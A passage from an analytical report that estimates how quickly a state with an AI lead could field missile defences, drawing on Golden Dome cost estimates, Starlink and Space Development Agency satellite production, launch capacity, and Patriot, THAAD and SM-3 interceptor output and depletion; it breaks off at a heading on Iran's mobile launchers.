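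The programme has also tested its command system. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (Easley, 2026) reports that the first two large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons. At least one took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The links matter because an orbiting interceptor would have only seconds to be given a target. The tests provide little evidence about whether an interceptor could hit its target.

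| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump orders the plan | Done |
| July 2025 | Congress provides $5.6 billion for orbiting interceptors | Done |
| June 2026 | Large test in New Mexico | Done |
| August 2026 | Guetlein announces that 12 companies have passed ground tests | Done |
| 2027 | First flight tests of orbiting interceptors | Planned |
| 2028 | First stage complete | Planned |
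| 2035 | Second stage complete | Planned |

The 2028 date is weak evidence of how fast the United States could field interceptors in orbit. Guetlein said in September that the first stage would focus on connecting existing capabilities, while the second would use "next-generation technologies". The Space Force will order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office judges it feasible. In April he had told Congress that the final design might not include orbiting interceptors because of their high cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

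Trump himself gave a shorter timetable in May 2025, when he said he expected the whole system to be working before his term ends in January 2029.

A lack of money may slow the work further. The administration asked for $18 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal year 2027 through a special budget bill, but in September the Senate majority leader indicated that the money was unlikely to come. Easley reports that the programme cannot hold its next tests without 2027 funding. Guetlein had committed 90 percent of the available money by August, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026).

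The companies passed the component tests about a year and a half after the order, which is quick compared with the Next Generation Interceptor. If AI had supplied those designs on the first day, it would have saved at most a year and a half of a roughly ten-year plan. AI could save more time by helping engineers correct the faults that flight tests reveal.

The American Physical Society expects a constellation against North Korea alone to take a decade or more to design and build, and a significant expansion to take about as long again. Abrahamson's estimate of five years to first deployment is still at the optimistic end of the range.

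### What the cost figures cover

The official cost estimate for Golden Dome rose from $175 billion in May 2025 to $185 billion in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates a cost of $1.2 trillion. The two estimates cover different periods and perhaps different systems.

| | Golden Dome programme | Congressional Budget Office |
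|---|---|---|
| Total | $185 billion | About $1.2 trillion, in 2026 dollars |
| Period | Ten years, through 2035 | 20 years |
| Basis | The Pentagon's own design, largely unpublished | A notional system that meets the aims of Trump's order |
| Contents | Not set out in public | Four layers of interceptors, with sensors, communications and operating costs |
| Orbiting interceptors | Possibly none | About 60 percent of the total |

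The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, had to devise its own design for Golden Dome because the Pentagon keeps most of the real one secret. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes Guetlein's objection that outside groups take the cost of an older system and "multiply it out". Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the estimate depends on assumptions about the number and type of orbiting interceptors. He credits the budget office with admitting that it does not know what Golden Dome will cost.

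The budget office's notional system has 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together. Uncrowned Armory's *US missile shield plan could cost $1.2 trillion, CBO says*, a secondary account, reports that the design allows two attempts at each missile. Allowing only one attempt would take about 3,900 satellites, close to the society's 4,000 for ten slow-burning Hwasong-15s but far below its 16,000 for ten solid-fuel Hwasong-18s. The budget office must therefore have assumed faster interceptors, quicker detection or slower-burning missiles than the society did for the Hwasong-18.

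Buying these satellites would cost $723 billion, and operating them another $20 billion, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion, at the budget office's average of $22 million each. Most of the money would pay for replacements, because drag from the upper atmosphere would bring each satellite down within about five years. The United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year.

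A state that planned to strike during a short window would need only that first set. It would therefore spend less than the 20-year total, but it would still have to build and launch all 7,800 before the window closed.

Supporters say cheaper launches have made the idea more practical. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, quoted in Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*, thinks the United States is "a lot closer than people recognize". The Missile Defense Agency disputes the society's findings.

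The supporters have a good case on launch prices. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reports that the studies behind an earlier estimate by the budget office assumed about $22,000 per kilogram. The society puts a launch on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket at about $1,400 per kilogram. It estimates that an interceptor and its supporting shell would together weigh 600 kilograms, so launching them would cost less than $1 million.

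The satellites themselves are now the main expense. The society knows of no Pentagon programme that has achieved commercial savings across a whole space system. Wood's $100,000 interceptor would be far cheaper than a $22 million one, even after adjusting for inflation, but nobody has built a working interceptor for close to his price.

AI might narrow that gap by cutting the cost of engineering and testing, but the defence starts at a large disadvantage. On the budget office's figures, the United States would need 780 more satellites, costing about $17 billion, for each extra missile in a salvo. The society estimates an extra missile would cost the attacker about $20 million.

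Suppose AI made the boost-phase interceptor satellites ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects for military hardware generally, and the missile cost $200 million including its silo and warhead. The defence would still spend more than eight times as much as the attacker.

### From a limited attack to full retaliation

Guetlein says the programme's priority is defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation strike is a surprise attack on a country's leaders, meant to stop them from ordering a response. It could involve only a few missiles, since a larger launch would give more warning. A rogue nation attack would come from a state with a small arsenal, such as North Korea.

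Defending against either does little to stop Russian or Chinese retaliation. If crews fired four of the existing ground-based interceptors at each target, they would run out after about eleven targets, even if none was a decoy. The budget office says its much larger system also could not "fully counter a large attack of the sort that Russia or China might" launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

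At 780 satellites per missile, defending against a salvo of a hundred missiles would require 78,000 satellites, and the first set would cost $1.7 trillion at the current estimated price. At the same ratio, the 100,000 orbiting interceptors in Pimpale's scenario could engage about 130 missiles at once.

A state that strikes first might need far fewer interceptors. If its disarming strike destroyed 90 of a rival's 100 missiles, a constellation built to stop ten could in principle engage the rest. The attacker would also know when to expect retaliation, so it could fire its interceptors without waiting 30 seconds for a decision. In the society's calculation for ten solid-fuelled missiles, removing that delay reduces the constellation from 36,000 interceptors to 16,000. The society acknowledges that some may value a limited defence because it makes a pre-emptive attack easier.

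Such a plan would leave little room for error. If 12 missiles survived instead of ten, or if a few interceptors failed, some missiles would get through, each perhaps carrying several warheads. A surviving submarine could fire many missiles within minutes from a place the attacker had not predicted. The rival could also fire before the attacking warheads landed, and the constellation would then have to intercept most of the rival's hundred missiles at once.

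## Satellite production and launch: Starlink and the Space Development Agency

The interceptor constellation in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would have 7,800 satellites in orbit at once. SpaceX already operates a larger constellation, Starlink, which provides internet access from low orbit. Starlink passed 11,000 satellites on 19 August 2026 and makes up about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Space Daily's *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites* (2026).

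The Pentagon has also tried to build satellites quickly and in large numbers. It set up the Space Development Agency in 2019, the year SpaceX launched its first batch of Starlinks. By early October 2026 the agency had launched 90 satellites. How long a leader would take to field weapons or sensors in orbit depends heavily on whether it could match SpaceX's record or the agency's.

### Starlink's pace

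| Date | Time since first batch | Starlink satellites |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | – | First batch launched |
| January 2021 | 1 year 8 months | 1,000 launched |
| End of 2024 | 5 years 7 months | About 7,650 launched |
| March 2026 | 6 years 10 months | 10,037 working |
| August 2026 | 7 years 3 months | More than 11,000 in orbit |

The March count comes from Mediasat's *Starlink насчитывает более 10 тысяч действующих спутников на орбите* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. According to Forrester's *SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX launched 3,180 satellites in 2025, or about 61 a week. Its factory must build roughly as many.

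SpaceX launched 1,589 Starlink satellites in the first half of 2026, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX за пів року вивела на орбіту 1589 супутників Starlink* (2026). That was 100 more than in the first half of 2025 but about 100 fewer than in the second half, so growth may have levelled off.

The rocket is a likely reason. SpaceX launched Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025. By some counts, the flight on 9 July 2026 was the 80th of the year, a pace of roughly 150 a year. About 80 percent of those flights carried Starlinks. SpaceX reuses the first stage, and one has now flown 36 times. Each flight needs a new upper stage, so SpaceX has to build about three a week.

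In *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, the satellite consultant Canales (2026) argues that launch capacity now limits every constellation more than money or radio spectrum does. Canales thinks the whole industry's schedule depends on Starship, a much larger rocket that SpaceX wants to make fully reusable. Starship was still a test programme in July 2026.

Other companies have not matched Starlink's pace. Wall (2026) reports in *Launch monster* that SpaceX has launched more satellites than the rest of the world combined. Amazon launched about 400 of its planned 3,232 satellites in 15 months, about a tenth of Starlink's yearly rate, even though it has plenty of money and no Pentagon procurement rules to follow. Amazon has to buy launches from other companies, including SpaceX, so the comparison suggests that owning a reusable rocket matters at least as much as having money.

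### The Space Development Agency's record

The agency orders small satellites in batches called tranches, with a new one every two years. Transport satellites pass data to one another by laser. Tracking satellites carry infrared sensors to detect and follow missiles.

| Batch | Satellites | First launch planned | First launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche 0 (demonstration) | 27 | 2022 | April 2023 |
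| Tranche 1, transport | 126 | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| Tranche 1, tracking | 28 | April 2025 | Not yet |
| Tranche 2 | About 250 | Autumn 2026 | Not yet |
| Tranche 3, tracking | 72 | 2029 | Not yet |

The Space Development Agency awarded the contracts for Tranche 1's transport satellites in February 2022, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches 21 communications satellites for the Space Development Agency* (2026). The first launch came three years and seven months later. Smith (2026) reports in *SDA’s Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* that the tranche will start delivering military capability in 2027, about five years after the contracts. That is still quick for the Pentagon, whose costliest programmes take over 12 years on average, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

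Rockets caused little of the delay. The agency's first three Tranche 1 launches all used Falcon 9, and each carried 21 satellites. At this year's pace, Falcon 9 makes ten flights in less than four weeks. The agency planned ten launches in ten months, according to Defense Daily's *Next SDA Tranche 1 Launches Likely In May Or June, Director Says*, but managed only three between September 2025 and July 2026. It then scheduled the fourth for 5 October. The countdown stopped automatically just before lift-off, and SpaceX moved the launch to 10 October at the earliest, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX*.

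Parts supply was the first problem. *Production scaling woes delay next Space Development Agency launches* (Albon, 2024) attributes the early delays mainly to financially troubled suppliers that struggled to expand production. Laser terminals and encryption devices were especially scarce, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that a key component, which several contractors bought from the same supplier, needed a redesign and new qualification tests after the 2023 design reviews, and that two contractors changed suppliers.

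The laser links are also hard to get working. Each terminal has to point a very narrow beam at another moving satellite, and satellites from different builders must connect. By July 2025 only two of Tranche 0's four builders had linked their satellites to each other in orbit, and both had bought terminals from the same company. Tranche 1's five satellite contracts use different terminal makers, none of which had made a link in orbit by then.

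Software caused further problems. One contractor's flight software had reached only laboratory testing when the programme began, and it was still immature at the main design review. General Dynamics, which is building the ground system, planned to reuse existing software that did not meet Pentagon cybersecurity rules. The estimated cost of this part of the work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million. Raytheon gave up a contract for seven tracking satellites after underestimating how much software they would need.

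More faults appeared after the first two launches, and the agency paused launches for nine months, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long pause, tech issues* (2026). Temperatures in orbit differed from the models' predictions, so engineers added parts to the remaining satellites to control their temperature. The agency had too few ground stations, and faulty electric thrusters kept some satellites from reaching their planned orbits. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 also left only a small team to help check the satellites.

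A satellite may need a long time in orbit before it becomes useful. Some Tranche 0 tracking satellites launched without the software for processing images on board because the contractor wanted to meet the launch date. The first of them received the software in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. The agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, now says he would accept a three-week launch delay to avoid a four-month delay in checking the satellites. In September 2026, he aimed to have all of Tranche 1 in orbit within six to eight months, according to Defense Daily's *Second Tranche 1 Data Layer Satellite Launch Weeks Away*.

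### The next orders

The Space Development Agency (2025) awarded about $3.5 billion for the 72 tracking satellites in Tranche 3, or nearly $50 million each, including their operation. The Space Force also plans to start launching ten missile-tracking satellites into higher orbits in fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028. BAE Systems won the $1.2 billion contract for these satellites in May 2025 and has completed the critical design review (Defense Daily, *BAE, Space Systems Command Complete Critical Design Review For Epoch Two Constellation*).

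SpaceX has won a $4.16 billion award for satellites and supporting systems that track aircraft and other airborne threats, according to the market news site Asianet Newsable. In May 2026 it received another $2.29 billion to build a secure military data network in orbit. Its work on these contracts will show how much of Starlink's production and launch speed carries over to military satellites. SpaceX owns its rockets and makes many of its own parts, so it should avoid some of the supplier problems. But the military satellites still need sensors and encryption that internet satellites do not.

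### How long launching would take

Once the satellites exist, a simple formula gives the time needed to launch them:

deployment time = (number × mass of each) ÷ (payload per launch × launches per year).

Falcon 9 can carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit and still land its first stage. The American Physical Society put the mass of an interceptor and its supporting shell at 600 kg. If the United States used every Falcon 9 for the budget office's constellation, at 150 launches a year, the time would be

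(7,800 × 0.6 tonnes) ÷ (17 tonnes × 150 per year) ≈ 1.8 years.

Radar satellites, which a leader might use to search for mobile launchers, would go up faster. Commercial ones can weigh as little as 100 kg. Suppose the leader wanted 1,000 larger ones at 500 kg each:

(1,000 × 0.5 tonnes) ÷ (17 tonnes × 150 per year) ≈ 0.2 years, or about 10 weeks.

Starlink uses most of the current flights, so a military programme that took none of Starlink's flights would have only about 30 launches a year. The last column of the table assumes that Starship works, carries 100 tonnes and flies 50 times a year.

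| Constellation | Every Falcon 9 flight | 30 Falcon 9 flights a year | Starship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,800 interceptors | 22 months | 9 years | 11 months |
| 1,000 radar satellites | 10 weeks | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 78,000 interceptors | 18 years | 92 years | 9 years |

These times are optimistic. Bulky satellites can fill a rocket before they reach its weight limit, and rockets carry less into more steeply inclined orbits. A constellation also needs satellites in many orbital planes, but each launch delivers them to roughly one. Satellites can take weeks or months to move between planes or climb to a higher orbit. Tranche 1's satellites, for example, have to climb to about 1,000 km after launch.

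The formula also leaves out production time. At Starlink's 2025 rate, a factory would need about two and a half years to build 7,800 interceptors, longer than Falcon 9 would need to launch them. The Space Development Agency has been ordering about 125 satellites a year, and at that rate the same number would take 62 years. Building 1,000 radar satellites would take about four months at Starlink's rate and eight years at the agency's.

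### How large a constellation can last

Satellites in low orbit wear out, so a state has to keep replacing them. The largest constellation it can keep up is

largest constellation = yearly output × working life.

A constellation of 10,000 satellites that last five years needs 2,000 replacements a year. Starlink's 2025 output of 3,180 could sustain about 15,900 satellites with the same lifespan. The Space Development Agency's 125 a year could sustain about 625, close to the 616 that GAO lists for Tranches 1 to 3 together.

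The agency has little room for further delay. GAO says full missile tracking needs satellites from all three tranches working together. Tranche 3 starts launching in 2029, and the first Tranche 1 satellites reach the end of their five-year design life in September 2030. If Tranche 3 slips by a year, as Tranche 1 did, the agency may start losing Tranche 1 satellites before the Tranche 3 satellites are ready.

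With heavier satellites, the number of rockets may be the limit. If every Falcon 9 launch carried interceptors, the present pace of launches could lift about 4,250 a year, enough to keep about 21,000 in orbit. At the budget office's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, they could engage 27 missiles launched together. Starship, on the assumptions above, would raise that to 53.

A state that needed the defense only briefly would face the same limit. If building the constellation takes longer than five years, the first interceptors fail before the last ones reach orbit. At these launch rates, neither rocket could launch all 78,000 interceptors in time. The state would have to launch far more often, make lighter interceptors, or destroy most of its rival's missiles first.

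### What AI could speed up

Many of the agency's problems involved design, software or coordination, where AI could help most. Better analysis might have found the error in the temperature models before launch. AI could also write and test flight software, and check that each contractor's ground system connects to the others. General Dynamics holds 22 working groups a week to keep these systems compatible. GAO also criticises the agency for having no single schedule for the whole constellation, and an AI system could easily keep one up to date.

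These savings would shorten the programme only where such work was holding it up. Even with perfect software, Tranche 1 would have had to wait for laser terminals and encryption devices. But without the parts shortage, the unfinished ground system would probably have delayed it, since ground tests were incomplete when the first satellites launched.

The Space Force's ten missile-tracking satellites give a rough idea of how much time AI could save. BAE completed the design review about 15 months after the contract, and the first launch will come 41 to 52 months after the contract. If AI cut the design work to three months, the first launch would still come 29 to 40 months after the contract, unless AI also sped up manufacturing and testing.

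Some parts are slow to make even with a good design. Large infrared sensors need wafers that stay extremely flat, and a manufacturer told GAO that producing them is slow and delicate. Joining smaller wafers together is easier but leaves gaps in the sensor's field of view. AI might improve the process or find a different sensor, but a factory would still have to make and test the sensors.

Launches have physical limits as well. Flying twice as often requires more upper stages, engines and ships for the boosters to land on, and possibly more pads. Propellant is less of a constraint for Falcon 9, which burns about 500 tonnes a flight. Starship burns around ten times as much, so frequent flights would require large new plants and tanks near the pads. AI scheduling could get more launches out of the existing pads, but SpaceX already launches every two or three days, so it has less waste to cut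 than a typical government programme.

Starlink is therefore stronger evidence against the argument from delay than the agency's record is for it. It shows that a country can put thousands of satellites into orbit within a few years, with ordinary engineers and a partly reusable rocket. A leader that already had a suitable satellite, a working production line and Falcon 9's launch rate could deploy 1,000 radar satellites within a year. An interceptor constellation would take longer, because nobody has yet built a working interceptor to mass-produce.

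### What a rival could build or destroy

China would struggle to match such a buildup quickly. It launched around 90 rockets in 2025, a little over half the number of Falcon 9 launches that year. Its two largest planned constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, are each meant to exceed 10,000 satellites, but each had fewer than 200 in orbit at the end of 2025. If China had the AGI lead, it would need about three years to launch the 7,800 interceptors, even assuming that every Chinese rocket could carry as much as a Falcon 9, and most cannot.

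As the threatened state, China could attack the leader's satellites without needing a constellation of its own. GAO cites Pentagon reports that China is developing lasers and other directed-energy weapons, jammers and anti-satellite weapons. China is also working on spacecraft that can grab and move satellites. Analysts have linked Russia to a possible nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

Large constellations can tolerate some losses. Sandhoo says each ring of 21 transport satellites can still work with 16 or 17. An interceptor constellation is more fragile during an attack, because only the satellites near the launch site can reach the missiles. The budget office's design allows two attempts at each of ten missiles, so about 20 interceptors would be within reach. A rival that destroyed ten of them just before launching would halve the number of attempts, and one that destroyed all 20 would leave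 a gap in the defense for a few minutes.

Orbits are predictable, so the rival could work out in advance which satellites to hit. Timing the attack would be much harder after a disarming strike, because the anti-satellite weapons and their command links would have to survive along with the missiles. The leader might also attack the anti-satellite weapons first. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink has announced that the United States already has weapons in orbit that can defend its forces against hostile action, though he declined to identify them.

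## Raising missile output: Patriot, THAAD and Standard Missile factories

Any estimate of how fast a factory could build orbiting interceptors is partly guesswork. But the United States already mass-produces three other interceptors that destroy their targets by hitting them, and in 2026 it began trying to multiply their output. Because their designs are finished, this effort tests how fast production can grow when demand is strong.

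The PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot system, protects a base or city from missiles near the end of their flight. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) hits them higher up and has a range of 150 to 200 km. The SM-3 (Standard Missile-3) launches from ships and hits its targets in space. These weapons mostly defend regions. An SM-3 destroyed an ICBM-class target in a 2020 test, but the three systems together could not stop a large ICBM attack.

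### Deliveries and targets

| Interceptor | Output in 2025 | Output in 2026 | Planned yearly capacity | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 620 | About 650 a year | 2,000 | End of 2030 |
| THAAD | About 96 | About 96 a year | 400 | 2032 |
| SM-3 (US deliveries only) | 39 expected | 66 expected | – | – |

Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3 MSE and THAAD, says it raised PAC-3 MSE output by more than 60 percent in two years. In January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to expand capacity to 2,000 a year, and Lockheed Martin (2026) later promised to triple capacity by the end of 2030. Going from 620 a year to 2,000 in five years requires growth of about 26 percent a year, the same annual rate as a 60 percent rise over two years. The company therefore only has to keep up its recent pace.

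It may not manage that this year. In April, Lockheed Martin (2026) promised record deliveries in 2026 but gave no number. A month later, Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the current rate at about 650 interceptors a year. That would be a record, but only 5 percent more than in 2025.

THAAD has a later target date of 2032. American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $35B to Lockheed for Missiles* (2026) reports a seven-year contract to raise output to 400 interceptors a year by then, which requires growth of about 27 percent a year.

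The SM-3 figures come from CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, which used Pentagon delivery schedules. The Pentagon wants to buy more SM-3s and requested 214 in its 2027 budget. Those missiles would start arriving 36 to 39 months after Congress provides the money.

### What the fighting with Iran used up

The United States fired many of these interceptors during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and again after its own war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The table shows estimates of their use in months of output, at yearly rates of 620 PAC-3 MSEs, 96 THAADs and 66 SM-3s.

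| Interceptor | Used in June 2025 | Months of output | Used in the first 39 days of the 2026 war | Months of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | At least 30 | Under 1 | 1,060–1,430 | 21–28 |
| THAAD | 100 to more than 150 | 13–19 | 190–290 | 24–36 |
| SM-3 | About 80 | 15 | 130–250 | 24–45 |

The Pentagon keeps its stocks secret, so these figures rest on leaks and outside estimates. TWZ's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S. During Iran’s Barrages* repeats a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed officials, that crews fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors in June 2025. Mezzofiore, Qiblawi and Araújo, in *US used about a quarter of its high-end missile interceptors*, cite two sources who put the number at more than 100 and possibly as many as 150. The Patriot figure covers only the defence of Al Udeid air base in Qatar. US forces fired 30 interceptors at 13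 missiles there, according to Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* (2026).

The 2026 ranges come from CSIS, as reported by Small Wars Journal (2026) for Patriot and Fox News for THAAD and SM-3. The true SM-3 figure is probably near the bottom of its range, because Pentagon sources told CNN that the Navy had used fewer Standard Missiles than the middle of the estimates implied. The top of the THAAD range also looks too high. By the end of July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS estimated that stocks had fallen from 452 to about 250, a drop of only about 200. New deliveries, at 96 a year, could explain only part of the difference.

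Patriot stocks fell furthest. Korte (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that 759 to 827 interceptors were left in late July, down from 2,330 before the war. The United States receives only about half of the PAC-3 MSE Patriot interceptors that Lockheed makes, since 17 other countries use them. If that share stays the same, replacing just the missiles used in the first 39 days of the war would take between three and a half and nearly five years.

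In September the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its Patriot, THAAD and ship-launched SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors since June 2025. It expects rebuilding the stockpile to take at least five years even if production rises, according to Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026). The Pentagon did not answer the office's questions, so the office compared reported use with total purchases, and it calls the result considerably uncertain.

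Park is more optimistic and estimates that SM-3 stocks will return to their prewar level by early 2029 and THAAD stocks by the end of that year. But Park made those estimates before the fighting resumed and counted only the missiles used in 2026.

### Why output grows slowly

All three interceptors use solid rocket motors. To make one, workers mix ammonium perchlorate, a chemical that supplies oxygen, with aluminium powder and a rubbery binder. They pour the mixture into the motor case and let it harden, which can take days. They then X-ray it for cracks and bubbles, which can make the motor burst when it fires. Hardening sets a minimum time for each motor, but a company can make many motors at once if it has enough mixers, casting pits and safe buildings.

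Ammonium perchlorate supply is another weak point, since the United States has long depended on a single domestic producer. A faster motor factory would not help much if this chemical or the other ingredients ran short. SpaceNews' *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck* describes a study that found motors and propellant ingredients to be a central problem for almost every major US missile. Raytheon, Ursa Major and X-Bow paid for the study, and the last two are newer companies that would profit from motor orders. The Pentagon's inspector general, who has less reason to exaggerate, also cited shortages of motors, explosives, propellants and skilled workers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Iran war has cost on average $246 million per day* (2026).

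An interceptor also needs a seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target. Boeing makes the PAC-3's seeker, so Lockheed cannot triple PAC-3 output unless Boeing triples its output of seekers. Each additional production line needs its own test equipment, because a small fault in the seeker may cause the interceptor to miss.

Workers are scarce, and Lockheed plans to raise output faster than it hires. It expects jobs at its plant in Camden, Arkansas, to increase from 1,200 to about 1,850 while PAC-3 MSE capacity more than triples. If those jobs are all for the PAC-3 MSE, each worker would have to produce about twice as many missiles. The company is counting partly on robots and better factory layouts, and AI could extend these improvements.

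Even a factory with room for an order takes years to fill it. Park divides the wait into three parts and gives the example of the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile:

- 6 months from the start of the fiscal year to a signed contract;
- 36 months from the contract to the first delivery;
- 11 months from the first delivery to the last.

The total is 53 months, and signing the contract on the first day would cut it only to 47. The 36 months include more than manufacturing, and they get longer when a company has more orders than it can handle or fits allied deliveries between American ones.

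The Pentagon apparently sped up its own THAAD deliveries by moving its orders ahead of its allies' in the queue. Earlier budget documents showed no deliveries to American forces between August 2023 and April 2027, because production had shifted to foreign orders such as Saudi Arabia's for 360 interceptors. Newer schedules show missiles arriving throughout 2026. The change gained the United States many months but did not increase total output.

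### Attempts to widen the chain

The Pentagon has begun signing long-term agreements with suppliers as well as with Lockheed. Boeing signed a seven-year deal in April to expand seeker production. L3Harris plans to nearly triple its output of PAC-3 rocket motors, according to the Vietnamese news report *Mỹ gây sốc khi chi hàng chục tỷ USD* (Soha). The company has a $4.7 billion deal for its Patriot work (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*) and a similar agreement to quadruple THAAD propulsion output (Swagath, 2026, *L3Harris to quadruple THAAD propulsion in contract with DoW, Lockheed*).

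Mack (2026) reports in *Pentagon boosting THAAD interceptor production with Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin deal* that Northrop Grumman, another motor supplier, has signed $3 billion in deals for rocket motors and THAAD components. Newer suppliers may eventually supply more motors, but before a new motor can go into an existing missile, engineers have to fire it on the ground, check that it behaves like the old one, and usually flight-test it.

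Lockheed may also make PAC-3s in Germany with the arms company Diehl, though the idea is still exploratory (Sprenger 2026, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*).

The quickest result so far has come from the car industry. GM Defense, a branch of General Motors, signed a contract on 6 August to make PAC-3 MSE housings and delivered the first batch on 28 August, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Gets GM Defense-Made PAC-3 MSE Components*. It used its existing casting and machining skills. The work may have taken longer than 22 days, because the companies could have started preparing before they signed the contract. Still, the case suggests that civilian factories can take over simple metal parts within weeks or months, though car plants have no comparable experience with propellant or seekers.

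Most of the other agreements are too recent to judge. The best evidence of actual growth is the 60 percent rise in PAC-3 MSE output, which Lockheed achieved before signing any of the 2026 agreements.

### Money, plant and materials

Park argues that time has replaced money as the main problem. Industry executives partly disagree. They say Congress must provide funds before companies can invest more heavily in parts and capacity, according to The Daily Record's *MD-based Lockheed Martin lands $58.6B Patriot missile deal amid rising stockpile concerns* (2026). The exact terms and delivery dates of many deals were still being negotiated in July.

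The government caused some of the delay. Lockheed signed its PAC-3 MSE agreement on 6 January and received the first contract on 10 April, but did not get most of the money until 29 July. The wait would have been longer if both contracts had not let work begin before the two sides settled the final terms. Congress has also passed a stopgap budget that runs to 11 December, which may hold up the much larger orders planned for 2027. A determined state could remove most of these delays.

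Years of small and irregular orders did more lasting damage. The budget request for THAAD interceptors rose from 37 in 2026 to 857 in 2027. The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026) reports an increase in PAC-3 MSEs from 233 to 2,798, though Park gives 3,203 for 2027. The Pentagon had proposed ending production of the SM-3 Block IB, an older version, in two successive budgets, but now wants 78 more. CSIS thinks the uncertainty helped push the price of a Block IB from about $9 million to nearly $24 million.

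Companies had little reason to build plants for orders that might disappear, so their factories are small. Their size now limits missile output, and expanding them takes time even with new money. In January Lockheed said it would build or modernise more than 20 facilities over three years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Lockheed Martin to produce 400 THAAD interceptors yearly*.

Shortages of parts and staff, rather than the capacity of the final assembly plant, may be limiting Patriot production. According to Park, Lockheed could already make 2,000 PAC-3 MSEs a year with its existing tools and buildings if it ran extra shifts and had enough parts and staff. If that is correct, a state with AGI could gain a lot by automating assembly and helping suppliers find and fix their shortages. It would still need more propellant, seekers and test equipment, some of which require new plants. Reaching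 2,000 a year before the end of 2030 therefore looks feasible for a determined state, but reaching it within a few months does not.

The starting rate matters even more when a state needs interceptors quickly. Suppose the leading state has a finished interceptor that can stop ICBM warheads and wants to fire four at each of the 200 warheads that one submarine might carry, which would take 800 interceptors. The table shows how long it would take to build them if output rises once a year.

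| Output in the first year | Yearly growth | Time to build 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 96, as for THAAD | None | 8.3 years |
| 96 | 27 percent, the THAAD plan | 4.9 years |
| 96 | 100 percent | 3.2 years |
| 620, as for PAC-3 MSE | None | 1.3 years |

Starting at THAAD's rate and doubling output every year would take more than twice as long to produce the same number of interceptors as running a line of Patriot's size with no growth. A leader could shorten its fielding lag most by building a large production line before it had AGI, but it would have to pay for the factories before it knew whether AGI would yield an interceptor worth making.

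## Finding mobile missile launchers: Iraq, Iran and radar satellites

The number of interceptors a leader needs depends on how many of its rival's missiles survive the first strike. Silos stay in one place, so most surviving missiles would be on submarines or mobile launchers. Air forces hunted mobile launchers in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran in 2025 and 2026, but they never stopped the launches completely, even with aircraft overhead for days or weeks.

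### Iraq, 1991

Iraq fired 88 Scuds, ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The fullest official account of the hunt for their launchers is the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force published in 1993. It counted about 1,500 strikes on Scud targets, which included factories, fixed launch sites and suspected hiding places as well as mobile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more.

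The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. The crews had usually hit something, but most of the targets seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on radar and in infrared.

Launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to little more than one a day afterwards. The patrols may have forced Iraqi crews to spend more time hiding, which helped the coalition because it wanted fewer missiles to land. Forcing crews to hide would help much less in a disarming strike, because a hidden launcher can still fire later.

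Satellites did not solve the problem of finding mobile launchers either. Thomson (1995), in *Satellite Vulnerability*, treats Iraq's success in hiding many of its launchers as a warning, and points out that a state can track reconnaissance satellites with inconspicuous equipment. The state then knows when to hide its launchers.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

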